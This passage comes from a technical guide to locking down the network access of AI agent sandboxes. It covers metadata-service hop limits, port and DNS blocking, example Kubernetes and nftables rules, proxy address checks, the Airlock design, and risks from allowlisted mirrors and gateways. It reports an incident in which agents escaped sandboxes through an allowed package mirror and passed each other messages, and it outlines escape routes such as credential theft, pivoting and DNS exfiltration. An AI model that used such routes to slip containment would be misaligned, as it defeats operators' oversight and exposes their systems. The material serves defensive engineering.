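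The hop limit is more useful. Each IP packet carries a number called its time to live. Every machine that forwards the packet subtracts one, and discards the packet if the result is zero. Amazon's hop limit sets this number for the reply that contains the token. If the limit is 1, the reply reaches the host, but the host can't forward it across the bridge into a container. If the limit is 2, the container gets the token. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, the limit can be any value from 1 to 64.

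The limit applies only to the token reply, so it doesn't protect a machine that still accepts requests without a token. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* therefore recommends requiring tokens, setting the limit to 1, and adding a network rule as a second layer.

Even both settings together may not be enough. For Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025), the security company Latacora required tokens, set the limit to 1 and tried to reach the metadata service from containers with different network arrangements:

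| Container's network | Could it reach the metadata service? |
|---|---|
| A bridge on the host, as in the earlier example | No |
| Its own network card on the cloud network | Yes |
| The host's network devices | Yes |

The host doesn't have to forward the reply in the second and third cases, so the limit never takes effect. Amazon recommends the second arrangement because it gives operators more control over each container's traffic. An operator could follow the usual advice, see it work in one test container, and then lose the protection by changing how the containers connect. Latacora also found that Amazon's network-level rules can't block the metadata service, so the operator has to block it on the host, using either a firewall or a setting in Amazon's container software.

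Default hop limits are another problem, because some newer ones favour compatibility with containers. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020) described a default of 1 as incompatible with containers that needed metadata. AWS's *IMDSv2* gives a default of 2 for machines that use the Amazon Linux 2023 image, so that containers can get tokens. An account-wide setting overrides the image's default, and a value set at launch overrides both. An operator should read the value from the running machine instead of assuming that the account's setting applies.

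If a host only runs sandboxes, the operator may be able to turn off its metadata service. This will break any software on the host that needs the service, but it protects the host's role however each container connects. The separate credential service for Kubernetes still needs its own block.

Routing can also expose the metadata service to other machines, even though a link-local address is usually assumed to be reachable only from the same machine. AWS warns that on some of its virtual machines, a virtual router elsewhere in the company's cloud network can forward traffic to the service if someone has disabled a default check on addresses.

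### Management ports

Most of the services in the next table use TCP, which sets up a connection before sending data. Hardware controllers also use UDP, which sends separate messages without a connection. The Kubernetes documentation lists the cluster ports, and Docker's documentation gives the two ports for Docker's own interface. The other ports in the table are the usual defaults.

| Port | Service | What it administers |
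|---|---|---|
| 22 | SSH | Linux machines and network equipment, through a command line |
| 3389 | Remote Desktop | Windows machines, through their normal desktop |
| 5985, 5986 | Windows remote management | Windows machines, through commands and scripts |
| 445 | Windows file sharing (SMB) | Shared files, and some functions of the machine itself |
| 443, and 623 over UDP | Server hardware controllers | A server's power, screen and startup disk, even with its operating system off |
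| 2375, 2376 | Docker | All containers on one host |
| 6443 | Kubernetes API | A whole cluster |
| 10250 | Kubelet | The containers on one machine in a cluster |
| 2379, 2380 | etcd | The database that holds a cluster's settings and secrets |
| 5432, 3306, 1433 | PostgreSQL, MySQL, Microsoft SQL Server | Business data and database accounts |
| 27017, 6379 | MongoDB, Redis | Application data, often including login sessions |

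Attackers already use several of these for lateral movement. Illumio's *AI Agents Are Escaping. What Happens Next?* lists Remote Desktop, SMB and SSH among the familiar routes. Illumio sells network segmentation products, so it has an interest in the subject, but this point is uncontroversial.

The risk from an open port depends on the service behind it. Docker's port 2375 has no encryption or login, and iximiuz Labs warns that anyone who can reach it can run Docker commands and probably take full control of the host. In Canonical's version of Kubernetes, the kubelet and etcd both require a client certificate, according to Canonical's *Services and ports*, so a sandbox that connects to either port can't administer anything without one. The operator should still block both ports in case an agent finds a certificate somewhere else.

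### Why the block should cover every port

Blocking only the ports in the table, perhaps to limit disruption, can leave other internal services reachable, because port numbers are only conventions and administrators often change them. METR uses port 2222 for the SSH sessions of its human testers. Canonical's version of Kubernetes has a management interface on port 6400, which few general lists would include. Kubernetes can also make services available on every machine in a cluster through any of the 2,768 ports from 30000 to 32767, a range that appears in HPE's *Kubernetes Port Requirements*.

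Port 443 is an even bigger problem for this approach because many administration pages and almost every public website use it. Blocking it everywhere would cut the sandbox off from most websites, and allowing it everywhere would leave the administration pages open, so the rules have to tell the two apart by destination address.

Blocking whole ranges on every port can cut the agent off from services it needs, such as a package mirror or a test database. This mistake is easy to notice, because an installation fails and somebody asks for an exception. If an operator instead blocks individual ports and forgets one, everything keeps working and nobody has a reason to look for the gap. Blocking the whole range also covers services that other teams later add at addresses within it.

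The port table is still useful for testing, since it gives the operator a list of connections that should fail.

An exception should name one port, so that allowing the package mirror on 443 doesn't also allow SSH to the same machine. Access to a filtering proxy on the host should be limited to one port too. Code inside Docker's older sandboxes reached the proxy at host.docker.internal:3128, and Docker blocked outside connections that bypassed it.

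Blocking management ports on public addresses is also useful. An agent that downloads packages and reads documentation rarely needs Remote Desktop or SMB on the internet. Blocking them gives some protection if the inventory missed an internal machine with a public address, and makes the sandbox less useful for attacking third parties. SSH is a harder choice because some developers use it to download code, although most code hosts also offer downloads over port 443.

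### Looking up internal names

The operator also has to decide whether code in the sandbox may look up internal names. An internal DNS server might answer a query for payroll.corp.example with 172.31.2.80. A firewall could block the connection to that address, but the lookup would already have revealed that the payroll machine exists and what its address is. An attacker could collect many such answers and use them later from another machine. Even if internal names are hidden, the operator still needs to block the addresses, as the earlier Docker exercise showed.

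The choice of DNS server matters because the sandbox usually needs to look up public names. On Azure, the default server at 168.63.129.16 resolves both public and internal names. Journey of the Geek's *DNS in Microsoft Azure* explains that it passes some queries to Microsoft's public servers and others to the customer's private zones. Azure's network security rules don't apply to these lookups unless a rule names the AzurePlatformDNS tag.

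In METR's system, a sandbox with no special settings can use the cluster's DNS server, but a service with no network can't. In one of the stricter virtual machine modes, the host answers lookups with placeholder addresses and a proxy outside the sandbox finds the real ones, so the sandboxed code never receives them.

For a sandbox with an internet-only policy, a public DNS server is probably the simplest choice. It can resolve the names of package and documentation sites, and it normally has no records of internal machines. If the agent needs an internal package mirror, the operator can add that one name and address to the sandbox's local hosts file. Some companies publish internal names in public DNS, so the operator should first look up a few internal names from outside the company to check that they don't resolve.

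AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* lists name lookup (DNS) and clock updates among the services that use link-local addresses. If a sandbox depends on one of those addresses for DNS, public websites will appear to be down if the operator blocks 169.254.0.0/16 before changing the sandbox's DNS server.

### An inventory for a small company

Suppose a company with 20 employees owns the network from the earlier example. Its cloud network is on AWS and uses 172.31.0.0/16, which includes the agent host and production machines. A VPN connects the cloud network to the office. The company runs its website on Kubernetes and wants its agents to have internet access. In the inventory below, addresses starting with 198.51.100 or 2001:db8 stand in for real public ones, because IANA reserves those ranges for documentation.

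| System | Address | In a standard range? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other containers on the agent host | 172.17.0.0/16 | Yes | Block |
| Cloud network, IPv4 | 172.31.0.0/16 | Yes | Block, with the exception below |
| Package mirror | 172.31.2.70, port 443 | Yes | Allow |
| Cloud network's DNS server | 172.31.0.2 | Yes | Block, and use a public server |
| Cloud network, IPv6 | 2001:db8:40::/56 | No | Block |
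| Production containers | 100.64.0.0/16 | Yes | Block |
| Production services | 10.96.0.0/16 | Yes | Block |
| Metadata service | 169.254.169.254 and fd00:ec2::254 | Yes | Block |
| Office network | 192.168.20.0/24 | Yes | Block |
| Agent host's public address | 198.51.100.7 | No | Block |
| Staff dashboard | 198.51.100.40 | No | Block |
| Customer database at a hosting company | 198.51.100.90 | No | Block |
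| Office router | 198.51.100.130 | No | Block |

The agent host's routing table lists its Docker bridge and its part of the cloud network. The provider's console shows the rest of the cloud network, its IPv6 range and the VPN, and the cluster's settings list the two production ranges. The customer database is the hardest entry to find because it is on another company's network and no route lists it. The only way to find it is to read the database's firewall settings, which allow connections from 198.51.100.7, the source address of the sandbox's traffic.

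Docker's older default list would not cover six of these entries: the production containers, the cloud network's IPv6 range and the four public addresses. Adding 100.64.0.0/10 would cover the production containers. The other five need their own entries, so the finished list contains the nine standard ranges, five extra entries and one exception for the package mirror.

Blocking all nine private ranges is safer than blocking only those the company uses today. If the office moves to 192.168.30.0/24 next year, the rule will still cover it. Blocking 169.254.170.23, the credential service for containers in Amazon's Kubernetes product, also guards against a future change. The service is available only to containers on the same machine, so the agent host can't use it now, but the block would matter if the company moved its sandboxes into the production cluster.

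The four public addresses need more attention because they can change. If the hosting provider moved the customer database to a new address, the old rule would no longer protect it. Giving the sandboxes their own outgoing public address would solve this, because the database would refuse connections from an address it didn't recognise. The company would still have to check the office router, since its login page may accept connections from anywhere.

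## Writing rules that block internal addresses and leave the internet open

The small company's inventory produced 14 entries to block (nine standard ranges and five extras) and one exception, the package mirror on port 443. The company also has to choose where to enforce the block, because data leaving the sandbox passes through several points where the rules could go.

### Where to enforce the block

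| Where the rules are | Who could undo them | What they miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | The agent's own code | Little, until the agent removes them | Almost nothing |
| Host firewall | Anyone who controls the host | Some traffic between containers on one bridge, and connections that a proxy on the host makes | Upkeep on every host |
| Kubernetes network policy | Anyone who may edit policies or start containers on the host's network | Traffic to the machine the sandbox runs on | A cluster whose network software enforces policies |
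| Cloud network rules | Anyone who may change the cloud account's network | Traffic that stays on the host, and the metadata service | The rules also restrict the host's own software |
| Filtering proxy | Anyone who controls the proxy's machine | Anything that can leave by another route | Some programs don't work through it |
| A network with no internal routes | Anyone who later links it to another network | Internal systems with public addresses, services on the host and the metadata service | A separate network to run |

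Rules further from the sandbox are generally harder for its code to remove, but they have less information about which program made a connection.

Firewall rules inside the sandbox give the least protection, because code with administrator rights can delete them. Agents often need those rights to install software, and Docker gives its agents administrator rights inside the virtual machine. Docker enforces its network policy on the host instead.

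The host firewall is the nearest point outside the sandbox, and it can still tell the sandbox's connections from the host's own.

A Kubernetes network policy can also treat each sandbox separately. It applies to pods (one or more containers that share an address), and network software on each machine turns it into local rules. Code in a pod could remove the policy if it had a powerful enough credential for the Kubernetes API, so Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* requires sandboxes to turn off automatic mounting of such credentials. The policy also wouldn't apply to a pod that uses its host's network devices, and the open-source Agent Sandbox project supplies a cluster rule that rejects these pods.

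According to the Kubernetes documentation, network policies don't block traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on. The kubelet on port 10250 may therefore stay reachable even if its address is in a blocked range. The operator may also need a host firewall.

Cloud network rules still apply if an agent takes over the host, unless the host's cloud credentials can change them. They are less precise because they apply after address translation. AWS has two kinds. Security groups contain only allow rules, so they can't directly express "everything except these ranges". Network ACLs can deny ranges, but they apply only to traffic that enters or leaves a subnet. An ACL would not stop the agent host at 172.31.2.1 from connecting to the database at 172.31.2.50, since both are in the subnet 172.31.2.0/24.

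A filtering proxy helps only if the sandbox has no other way out. Operators usually point programs at a proxy by setting environment variables, and a program can ignore them. If a direct route is still open, malicious code will use it.

The last option is to put the agent host on a network with no route to the company's other systems. METR goes further in some modes of Hawk, its evaluation system, where the sandbox has no network card and can reach the internet only through a proxy outside it.

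For a company this size, a host firewall and a separate cloud network are probably the best combination. The firewall blocks access to the metadata service and the host's own services, and the separate network still limits what an agent can reach if it gains control of the host. The company would have to move the package mirror into the new network or add a narrow link to the mirror.

### The policy in Kubernetes

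If the company ran its sandboxes in a Kubernetes cluster, this policy would block the inventory's addresses and leave the rest of the internet open:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: internet-only
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 0.0.0.0/0
        except:
        - 10.0.0.0/8
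        - 100.64.0.0/10
        - 127.0.0.0/8
        - 169.254.0.0/16
        - 172.16.0.0/12
        - 192.168.0.0/16
        - 198.51.100.7/32
        - 198.51.100.40/32
        - 198.51.100.90/32
        - 198.51.100.130/32
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: "::/0"
        except:
        - "::1/128"
        - "fc00::/7"
        - "fe80::/10"
        - "2001:db8:40::/56"
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 172.31.2.70/32
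    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 443
```

The first five lines give the object's kind, name and namespace (a named group of objects within the cluster). The empty `podSelector` applies the policy to every pod in that namespace, so the company should keep only sandboxes there.

A policy with `policyTypes: Egress` covers a pod's outgoing connections. Kubernetes then blocks all of them except those a rule allows, and it lets replies to allowed connections back in.

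The first `ipBlock` allows every IPv4 address except the listed ones. Six of the exceptions are the standard ranges and four are the company's public addresses, which need a /32 suffix because Kubernetes expects a range. The second `ipBlock` does the same for IPv6, and its last exception is the company's cloud range. The loopback entries have no effect, because a pod can always connect to itself, but they keep the list identical to the inventory.

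The final rule allows the package mirror, on one address and one port.

### The policy on the host

The company actually runs its sandbox in Docker, on one host. The equivalent rules for nftables, the standard Linux firewall, are:

```
table inet sandbox {
  set internal4 {
    type ipv4_addr
    flags interval
    elements = { 10.0.0.0/8, 100.64.0.0/10, 127.0.0.0/8,
                 169.254.0.0/16, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16,
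                 198.51.100.7, 198.51.100.40,
                 198.51.100.90, 198.51.100.130 }
  }
  set internal6 {
    type ipv6_addr
    flags interval
    elements = { ::1, fc00::/7, fe80::/10, 2001:db8:40::/56 }
  }
  chain outgoing {
    type filter hook forward priority -10; policy accept;
    iifname != "docker0" accept
    ip daddr 172.31.2.70 tcp dport 443 accept
    ip daddr @internal4 drop
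    ip6 daddr @internal6 drop
  }
  chain to_host {
    type filter hook input priority -10; policy accept;
    iifname != "docker0" accept
    ct state established,related accept
    icmpv6 type { nd-neighbor-solicit, nd-neighbor-advert } accept
    drop
  }
}
```

`table inet` makes a group of rules that can handle both IPv4 and IPv6. The two sets hold the blocked addresses, and `flags interval` lets a set contain ranges as well as single addresses.

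The chain called `outgoing` handles traffic that the host forwards from one network device to another, such as from docker0 to eth0. Its priority of -10 makes it run before Docker's own filtering rules, and `policy accept` lets through anything that no line matches. The four rules then work as follows:

1. Traffic that didn't come from docker0 passes. This includes replies from websites, which arrive through eth0.
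2. The sandbox may connect to the package mirror on port 443.
3. The firewall drops everything else that the sandbox sends to a listed IPv4 address.
4. It does the same for IPv6.

The second chain, `to_host`, covers connections to the host itself, including the bridge's address, 172.17.0.1. Linux doesn't forward these, so they never enter the first chain. The first rule again ignores traffic from other devices. The second allows replies to connections that the host opened, and the third allows the messages that IPv6 machines use to find each other on a link. The last line drops the rest. If the company later adds a filtering proxy on the host, the chain will need another accept line for the proxy's port.

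An accept in these chains doesn't override Docker's rules, which still run afterwards, but a drop is final. Dropped connections get no reply, so a program in the sandbox waits until it times out. `reject` would return an error at once, which saves time when an agent tries a blocked address by mistake.

Neither chain reliably covers traffic between two containers on docker0, because the bridge can pass it directly between them. The company can block this traffic in Docker's settings, or give each sandbox its own bridge and add each bridge's name to the rules.

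### Why order matters only on the host

The firewall checks each chain from top to bottom and stops at the first matching accept or drop. If the package mirror's line came after the IPv4 drop, the firewall would block the mirror, because its address, 172.31.2.70, is inside 172.16.0.0/12. Moving the first line to the bottom would block replies from every website, because the host changes their destination back to 172.17.0.2, which is also in a blocked range, before they reach this chain.

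Rule order has no effect in Kubernetes, because a connection is allowed if any rule matches it. Agent Sandbox's reference manual describes its policies the same way. An address listed under `except` is excluded only from that block, so another rule can still allow it. This is why the mirror's rule can come last and still work.

This also means that a second policy can undo the first. If another team adds a policy that allows 10.0.0.0/8 for the same pods, Kubernetes combines the two and the pods can reach that range. Standard Kubernetes network policies have no deny rules to prevent this. METR avoids the problem with Cilium, network software that supports deny rules. A cluster-wide policy blocks sandboxes from METR's main cloud subnet and two credential services, whatever an individual task's settings allow.

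The two rule sets also fail differently if the author forgets IPv6. Kubernetes would block all IPv6 connections if the second `ipBlock` were missing, but the firewall would allow all of them, including those to the company's own machines, if the `outgoing` chain lacked its last line.

Other products resolve conflicts between rules differently. Hawk checks its request rules in order and applies the first match. In Docker's older proxy, the most specific name pattern took precedence, so a rule for api.example.com overrode one for *.example.com. According to Docker's *Manage cloud network policy*, deny rules take precedence over allow rules, so an operator who denies a range can't open one address inside it. Copying a working rule list from one of these products to another could therefore change the policy.

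### Keeping public names working

Both rule sets block the company's internal DNS servers, so the sandbox needs a public server and a hosts-file entry for the package mirror. In Kubernetes, these lines in the pod's specification provide both:

```yaml
dnsPolicy: None
dnsConfig:
  nameservers: ["8.8.8.8", "1.1.1.1"]
hostAliases:
- ip: 172.31.2.70
  hostnames: ["mirror.corp.example"]
```

`dnsPolicy: None` stops Kubernetes from giving the pod the cluster's DNS server, and the next two lines supply public servers run by Google and Cloudflare. `hostAliases` creates the hosts-file entry. In Docker, the operator can do the same by starting the container with `--dns 8.8.8.8 --dns 1.1.1.1 --add-host mirror.corp.example:172.31.2.70`.

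The DNS settings need to be combined with the block on internal addresses because they only change which DNS server ordinary programs use. Code in the sandbox could still query the cluster's DNS server directly if that server's address were reachable.

vicentefb (2026) proposed a default internet-only policy for the Agent Sandbox project in pull request 287, *feat: default network policy per SandboxTemplate*. One reviewer objected that blocking the cluster's DNS server would break most agents' work, and that users might respond by copying a policy that allowed everything. Another was more worried about leaving every agent open by default, since a user who copies a loose policy has at least made a choice. vicentefb kept the block and made the software add the two public DNS servers automatically, which answers much of the first objection. Agents that need an internal service will still fail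 until someone writes a rule allowing it.

### What four real systems block

Agent Sandbox released this default in version 0.2.1. The pull request's policy, as of February 25, 2026, has the same structure as the worked example but a shorter list of blocked ranges. It blocks the three private ranges and 169.254.0.0/16 for IPv4, and only fc00::/7 for IPv6. In the small company's inventory, it would miss the same six entries as Docker's older list.

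Another reviewer pointed out this gap, since some clusters use non-standard ranges, and suggested detecting them automatically. vicentefb replied that administrators of such clusters can write their own policy. This is reasonable, but the Agent Sandbox release notes say the default blocks "VPC subnets" (the cloud network's internal ranges) without mentioning the exception, so an administrator who read only the notes might not realise that a custom policy was necessary. The command `kubectl get networkpolicy -o yaml` prints the ranges in a particular cluster's policies.

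The policy belongs to a template, so 1,000 sandboxes made from one template share it. This reduces the load on Kubernetes and lets an administrator update the policy for all of them at once. One user complained that a shared policy doesn't suit their system, which gives each sandbox different internet access. The released version lets such users turn off the default policy by setting `networkPolicyManagement` to `Unmanaged`, but they then have to supply every network rule themselves.

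Google Cloud's product has a similar default, but a tutorial on Google's developer forum uses a looser policy. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces* allows IPv4 connections to everything except 169.254.169.254 and the three private ranges, and a separate rule allows connections to the cluster's DNS server. The sandbox can reach that server even though it normally has a private address, because a connection only has to match one rule. The sandbox can therefore look up internal names, but it can't connect to most of the addresses they resolve to. The policy has no IPv6 rule, so Kubernetes blocks IPv6 entirely.

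Docker's older sandboxes had an internet-only policy for web traffic, which blocked the eight ranges described earlier. Docker's *Default security posture* now describes an allowlist policy, in which a sandbox can make TCP connections only to destinations that a rule allows. UDP is off unless the user turns on an experimental feature, and ICMP, which ping uses, stays blocked. The sandbox's name lookups go through a resolver that applies the same policy.

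A user can still choose the "Open" preset, which allows all traffic, possibly including traffic to internal addresses. In May 2026, Docker stated that sandboxes blocked private, loopback and link-local addresses, but its current description of the defaults leaves this out. Docker also gives an example of a single rule that opens port 22 on the private address 10.1.2.3. Anyone who uses "Open" should add deny rules for the whole inventory. The command `sbx policy check network 172.31.2.50:5432` reports whether the policy would allow a connection to the database. If the user leaves out the port, the command assumes 443.

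These rules also don't apply when an agent moves from a laptop to Docker's cloud sandboxes, which have a separate policy. The cloud policy now denies everything by default, but Docker says accounts created before that change still allow everything that no rule denies.

Hawk is the strictest of the four. By default, a sandbox can contact only the cluster's DNS server and the other containers in its own test. The task or the person running it has to request any other access. The cluster-wide deny list covers 169.254.169.254, 169.254.170.23 and METR's own networks rather than every private range, so if METR linked another network to its main one, it might have to add that network to the list.

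| System | Public internet by default | Internal addresses by default | Name lookup by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Sandbox | Open | Four IPv4 ranges and one IPv6 range blocked | Public servers |
| Google's tutorial | Open for IPv4 | Three private ranges and one metadata address blocked | Cluster's server |
| Docker, early 2026 | Open for web traffic | Eight ranges blocked | By the proxy, for web requests |
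| Docker, current | Only listed destinations | Closed unless a rule allows them | Resolver that applies the policy |
| Hawk | Closed | Closed | Cluster's server |

Systems with an allowlist have a practical advantage in blocking internal addresses, because they block even the internal machines that the operator forgot about. Whether the internet should be open by default is a separate dispute.

### Names that resolve to internal addresses

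A firewall compares addresses, but a filtering proxy usually receives a name. The sandbox asks the proxy for docs.example.com, and the proxy looks up the address and opens the connection. Whoever controls example.com decides which address the lookup returns, and could choose 172.31.2.50 or 169.254.169.254. If the proxy checks only the name, it may connect the sandbox to the company's database.

The host firewall in the worked example would not prevent this, because the proxy runs on the host. Its connections don't come from docker0, so the `outgoing` chain never handles them. Adding a proxy can therefore reopen a route that the firewall had closed.

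This can happen without an attack on the proxy. A company might allow *.corp.example because it hosts its public documentation there, and forget that payroll.corp.example resolves to an internal address.

Docker's older proxy first compared the requested name with its rules. If no rule explicitly allowed the name, the proxy checked the server's address and refused connections to blocked ranges. This caught alternative names for the host itself, such as `ip6-localhost`. But the proxy skipped this check "for performance" if the user had explicitly allowed the name. The exemption also let users make a service on their own machine reachable by allowing `localhost` with a port number.

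The danger was small with the default rules because they allowed only Anthropic's names, and Anthropic would have had to point one of them at a private address. The risk grew with each name the user added, especially with patterns such as *.example.com, which cover names the user has never seen. The exemption also removed the address check for the names a sandbox was most likely to use. Docker's current description of its defaults doesn't mention the exemption, so users should test for it.

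Hawk's proxy has no such exemption. Even when the person running a test has allowed a hostname, the proxy looks up its address and refuses to connect if the address is in a private or reserved range. It looks up only IPv4 addresses, so METR doesn't need to keep a list of IPv6 ranges, but requests to sites that have only an IPv6 address return an error.

The check has to apply to the address the proxy actually connects to. Suppose a proxy looks up a name, approves a public address, and then passes the name to another program that looks it up again. The name's owner could return a public address the first time and an internal one the second. The proxy should look up the name once, check the result, and connect to that same address.

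Even a correct check misses internal addresses that aren't on its list. The small company's staff dashboard has a public address, so a proxy that refuses only private and reserved ranges would connect to it. The company would have to add its five extra entries to the proxy's list too. As a second layer, it could run the proxy under a separate user account and add a firewall rule for that account.

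Standard Kubernetes policies can match only address ranges, but Cilium can also match names. In Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy*, Cilium watches the sandbox's DNS lookups to match an allowed name to its addresses. An operator who uses name-based rules should keep a separate deny rule for internal ranges, as METR does.

### What a proxy costs

Filtering through a proxy can break ordinary software. When a Hawk test lists the sites it needs, the sandbox's programs have to use the proxy's settings. An SSH client or a Java program that ignores those settings can't reach the sites. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to each site, so programs that accept only the site's original certificate fail. The proxy also doesn't support WebSockets, HTTP/2 or gRPC, which some services require.

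METR accepts these drawbacks partly because the proxy can check more about a request than its destination. For sites on the simple list, the proxy allows only requests that normally read data, with an exception that lets an agent download code from GitHub but not upload any. A firewall can't tell these requests apart because the traffic is encrypted.

If a test needs the whole internet, Hawk can use a different setup that works with more programs. The sandbox has no network card, name lookups return placeholder addresses, and every outgoing TCP connection goes to the proxy automatically. Programs need no special settings and receive the site's own certificate. However, ping and most UDP traffic fail, and each pod can have at most 64 simultaneous connections to the proxy and its neighbouring containers.

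Docker uses both methods. Web traffic goes through an ordinary proxy, and the host forwards other TCP connections even if the program isn't set up to use a proxy. The network policy applies to both kinds of traffic.

### Moving enforcement outside the agent's machine

An agent that takes over the host can switch off both the host firewall and a proxy on the host. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, proposes a design in which the policy would survive such a takeover. The paper cites OpenAI's report of agents escaping their sandboxes as part of its motivation.

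Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host's operating system. One runs the agent, and the other, the Airlock machine, holds the policy, the credentials and the network connection.

When the agent's code tries to contact a website, a small program intercepts the attempt and sends it to the Airlock machine through memory that only the Airlock machine and the agent's virtual machine share. The Airlock machine checks the destination against the policy and, if the connection is allowed, opens it through its own network card and passes the data back. An agent that takes complete control of its virtual machine can forge requests, but it has no other network device to use. The processor's firmware also stops it from sharing memory with the host, so it can't easily use the host to carry its data.

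Abdollahi and colleagues measured the overhead by running 12 tasks six times in each arrangement, using the agent software OpenClaw and the model GPT-6.1 Sol. The comparison system used the same policies but kept everything in one virtual machine.

| Average | One machine | Airlock | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 7% |
| Local processing in a task | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds | 33% |
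| One local tool call | 1.04 seconds | 1.28 seconds | 23% |

The whole task slows down much less than the local processing because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Data transfer between the agent and the program that enforces the policy was 51–70% slower, but still ran at 4.1 gigabits per second or more, faster than the test board's network card. Throughput for saving small pieces of data safely to disk fell by 35%, more than for other file operations.

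Airlock can also keep an audit log on an outside service, so that an attacker who later takes over the Airlock machine can't rewrite the log. Each new encrypted web connection waits for its log entry, which adds about a quarter of a second. With the log on, the average task took 95.0 seconds, about 11% longer than in one machine.

These figures are provisional. Processors with the necessary Arm features were not on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board that imitates them in software. They expect less overhead on real hardware. They also didn't check whether the agents' answers were correct. The agents took slightly more steps with Airlock, which accounts for some of the extra time per task.

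The design is also secure only if the firmware and the Airlock machine have no exploitable flaws, and the Airlock machine has to process requests from a hostile agent. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of services that the policy allows, which was how OpenAI's agents got out. If Airlock's policy had allowed OpenAI's package service, the agents could have sent the same requests through the Airlock machine.

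## Restricting the internal services an agent is allowed to use

The small company's rules make one exception, for the package mirror at 172.31.2.70. Most sandboxes need a few such exceptions. An agent may also use an internal name server, a model gateway (which forwards requests to the model's provider and adds the company's key) or tool servers (which carry out actions for the agent, such as reading a support ticket).

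The firewall on the agent host controls connections that leave the sandbox, but not connections that the mirror opens, because those start on another machine. If code in the sandbox can get the mirror to open a connection, the code can use the mirror to reach addresses that the company meant to block.

### What each permitted service adds

Suppose the company runs all four kinds of service on 172.31.2.0/24, next to the database and the build server:

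| Permitted service | First step, which the rules allow | Second step, from the service |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Download a package | The internet, the database, the build server, and every machine that installs from the mirror |
| Name server | Look up a name | DNS servers on the internet, and a list of internal machines |
| Model gateway | Send text to the model | The model's provider, using the company's cloud credentials |
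| Tool server | Read a support ticket | The ticket system, and any database the tool server can log in to |

Letting the agent reach the mirror could by itself undo most of the company's block. The database trusts every machine on its subnet, including the mirror, so code that took over the mirror could read the database in two steps. It could reach the production web server in three steps by going through the build server. Opening only port 443 on the mirror doesn't prevent this, because the software the code would attack listens on that port.

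Code can sometimes reach outside its sandbox through a service without taking over that service. A name server passes each lookup on to whoever runs the domain, so code can send out small pieces of data inside the names it looks up. In the OpenAI incident, agents left each other messages using the same permissions they needed to install packages. JFrog's security advisories for Artifactory, the package service in that incident, list six flaws from July and August 2026 that could make the server send requests its owner didn't intend. Exploiting one of them required only permission to read packages of a certain type, and the server passed the reply back to the user.

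Such requests can also go inwards. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-7471* describes a flaw in a package registry made by GitLab, which sells software for storing and building code. A user who controlled one of the registry's upstreams (the outside sources it fetches packages from) could make it contact internal machines. The flaw is rated low severity (3.5 out of 10), but a firewall on the agent host wouldn't have stopped the registry's requests.

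Model gateways carry a different risk because they hold valuable credentials. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19889* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers a flaw in GitLab's model gateway. Someone with access to GitLab's agent platform could redirect model requests to an outside server and obtain the gateway's credentials for Google's or Amazon's cloud models. A second flaw, in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-75871* (2026), also exposed private signing keys. GitLab has fixed both. Even if a sandbox can contact only a model gateway, flaws like these may let code that can log in to the gateway obtain cloud credentials.

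### GitLab's four recommendations

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) uses the OpenAI incident to argue that each entry on an allowlist is a server with its own flaws and connections, and that an agent gains the reach of any server it can take over. Operators usually judge each entry by what data could leave through it. GitLab sells an agent platform with a sandbox, but OpenAI's own account of the incident supports the argument. The same reasoning applies to the single exception in an internet-only policy.

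GitLab first recommends blocking the parts of the mirror that a build client never uses. A client downloads files, so it has no reason to call the administration interface, the configuration pages or the page that renews login tokens. A firewall can't separate these from downloads, because they all use encrypted connections on port 443. The company could put a small web server in front of the mirror to decrypt each request and pass on only package downloads. This would break some features. For example, npm, the JavaScript package manager, checks packages for known flaws by uploading a list of them.

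OpenAI's experience suggests that this isn't enough by itself. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory, restricted the types of request that agents could make, and removed a shared credential from new workloads. But agents were using the rebuilt service to reach the internet again by July 8. An operator can close unneeded pages, but the next flaw may be in the download function, which has to stay open.

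The second recommendation, limiting the mirror's outgoing connections to the registries it serves, would probably have helped more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had internet access only to fetch packages, but agents could make it send any internet request. A firewall outside the mirror would have blocked requests to any site other than those registries, whichever flaw produced them. GitLab mentions only registries, but the same firewall should also block the mirror's connections to the company's internal addresses.

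Large registries share their addresses with many other websites and change them often, so a rule based on addresses is hard to maintain. A filtering proxy between the mirror and the internet can match domain names instead, as long as it also checks the address each name resolves to. The proxy should let the mirror download packages from a registry but not upload them, because anyone with an account can publish a package containing stolen data.

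Third, GitLab recommends watching the mirror's traffic, which is normally monotonous. It suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, calls to administration pages, and repeated requests for packages that don't exist. Alerts for nonexistent packages will produce some false alarms, since models sometimes invent package names. An alert helps only if it leads to action. After the port sweep alert in June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

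Operators should treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet, which includes installing updates promptly. On August 28, JFrog disclosed a flaw in Artifactory that, under the default settings, could let anyone able to connect become an administrator without logging in. The Canadian government's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (Cyber Centre, 2026) cites reports that attackers were already using it. A company that considered its Artifactory mirror internal might have left the update until the next maintenance window. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* adds that sensitive services should check each caller's identity and permissions themselves, which a database that trusts its whole subnet does not do.

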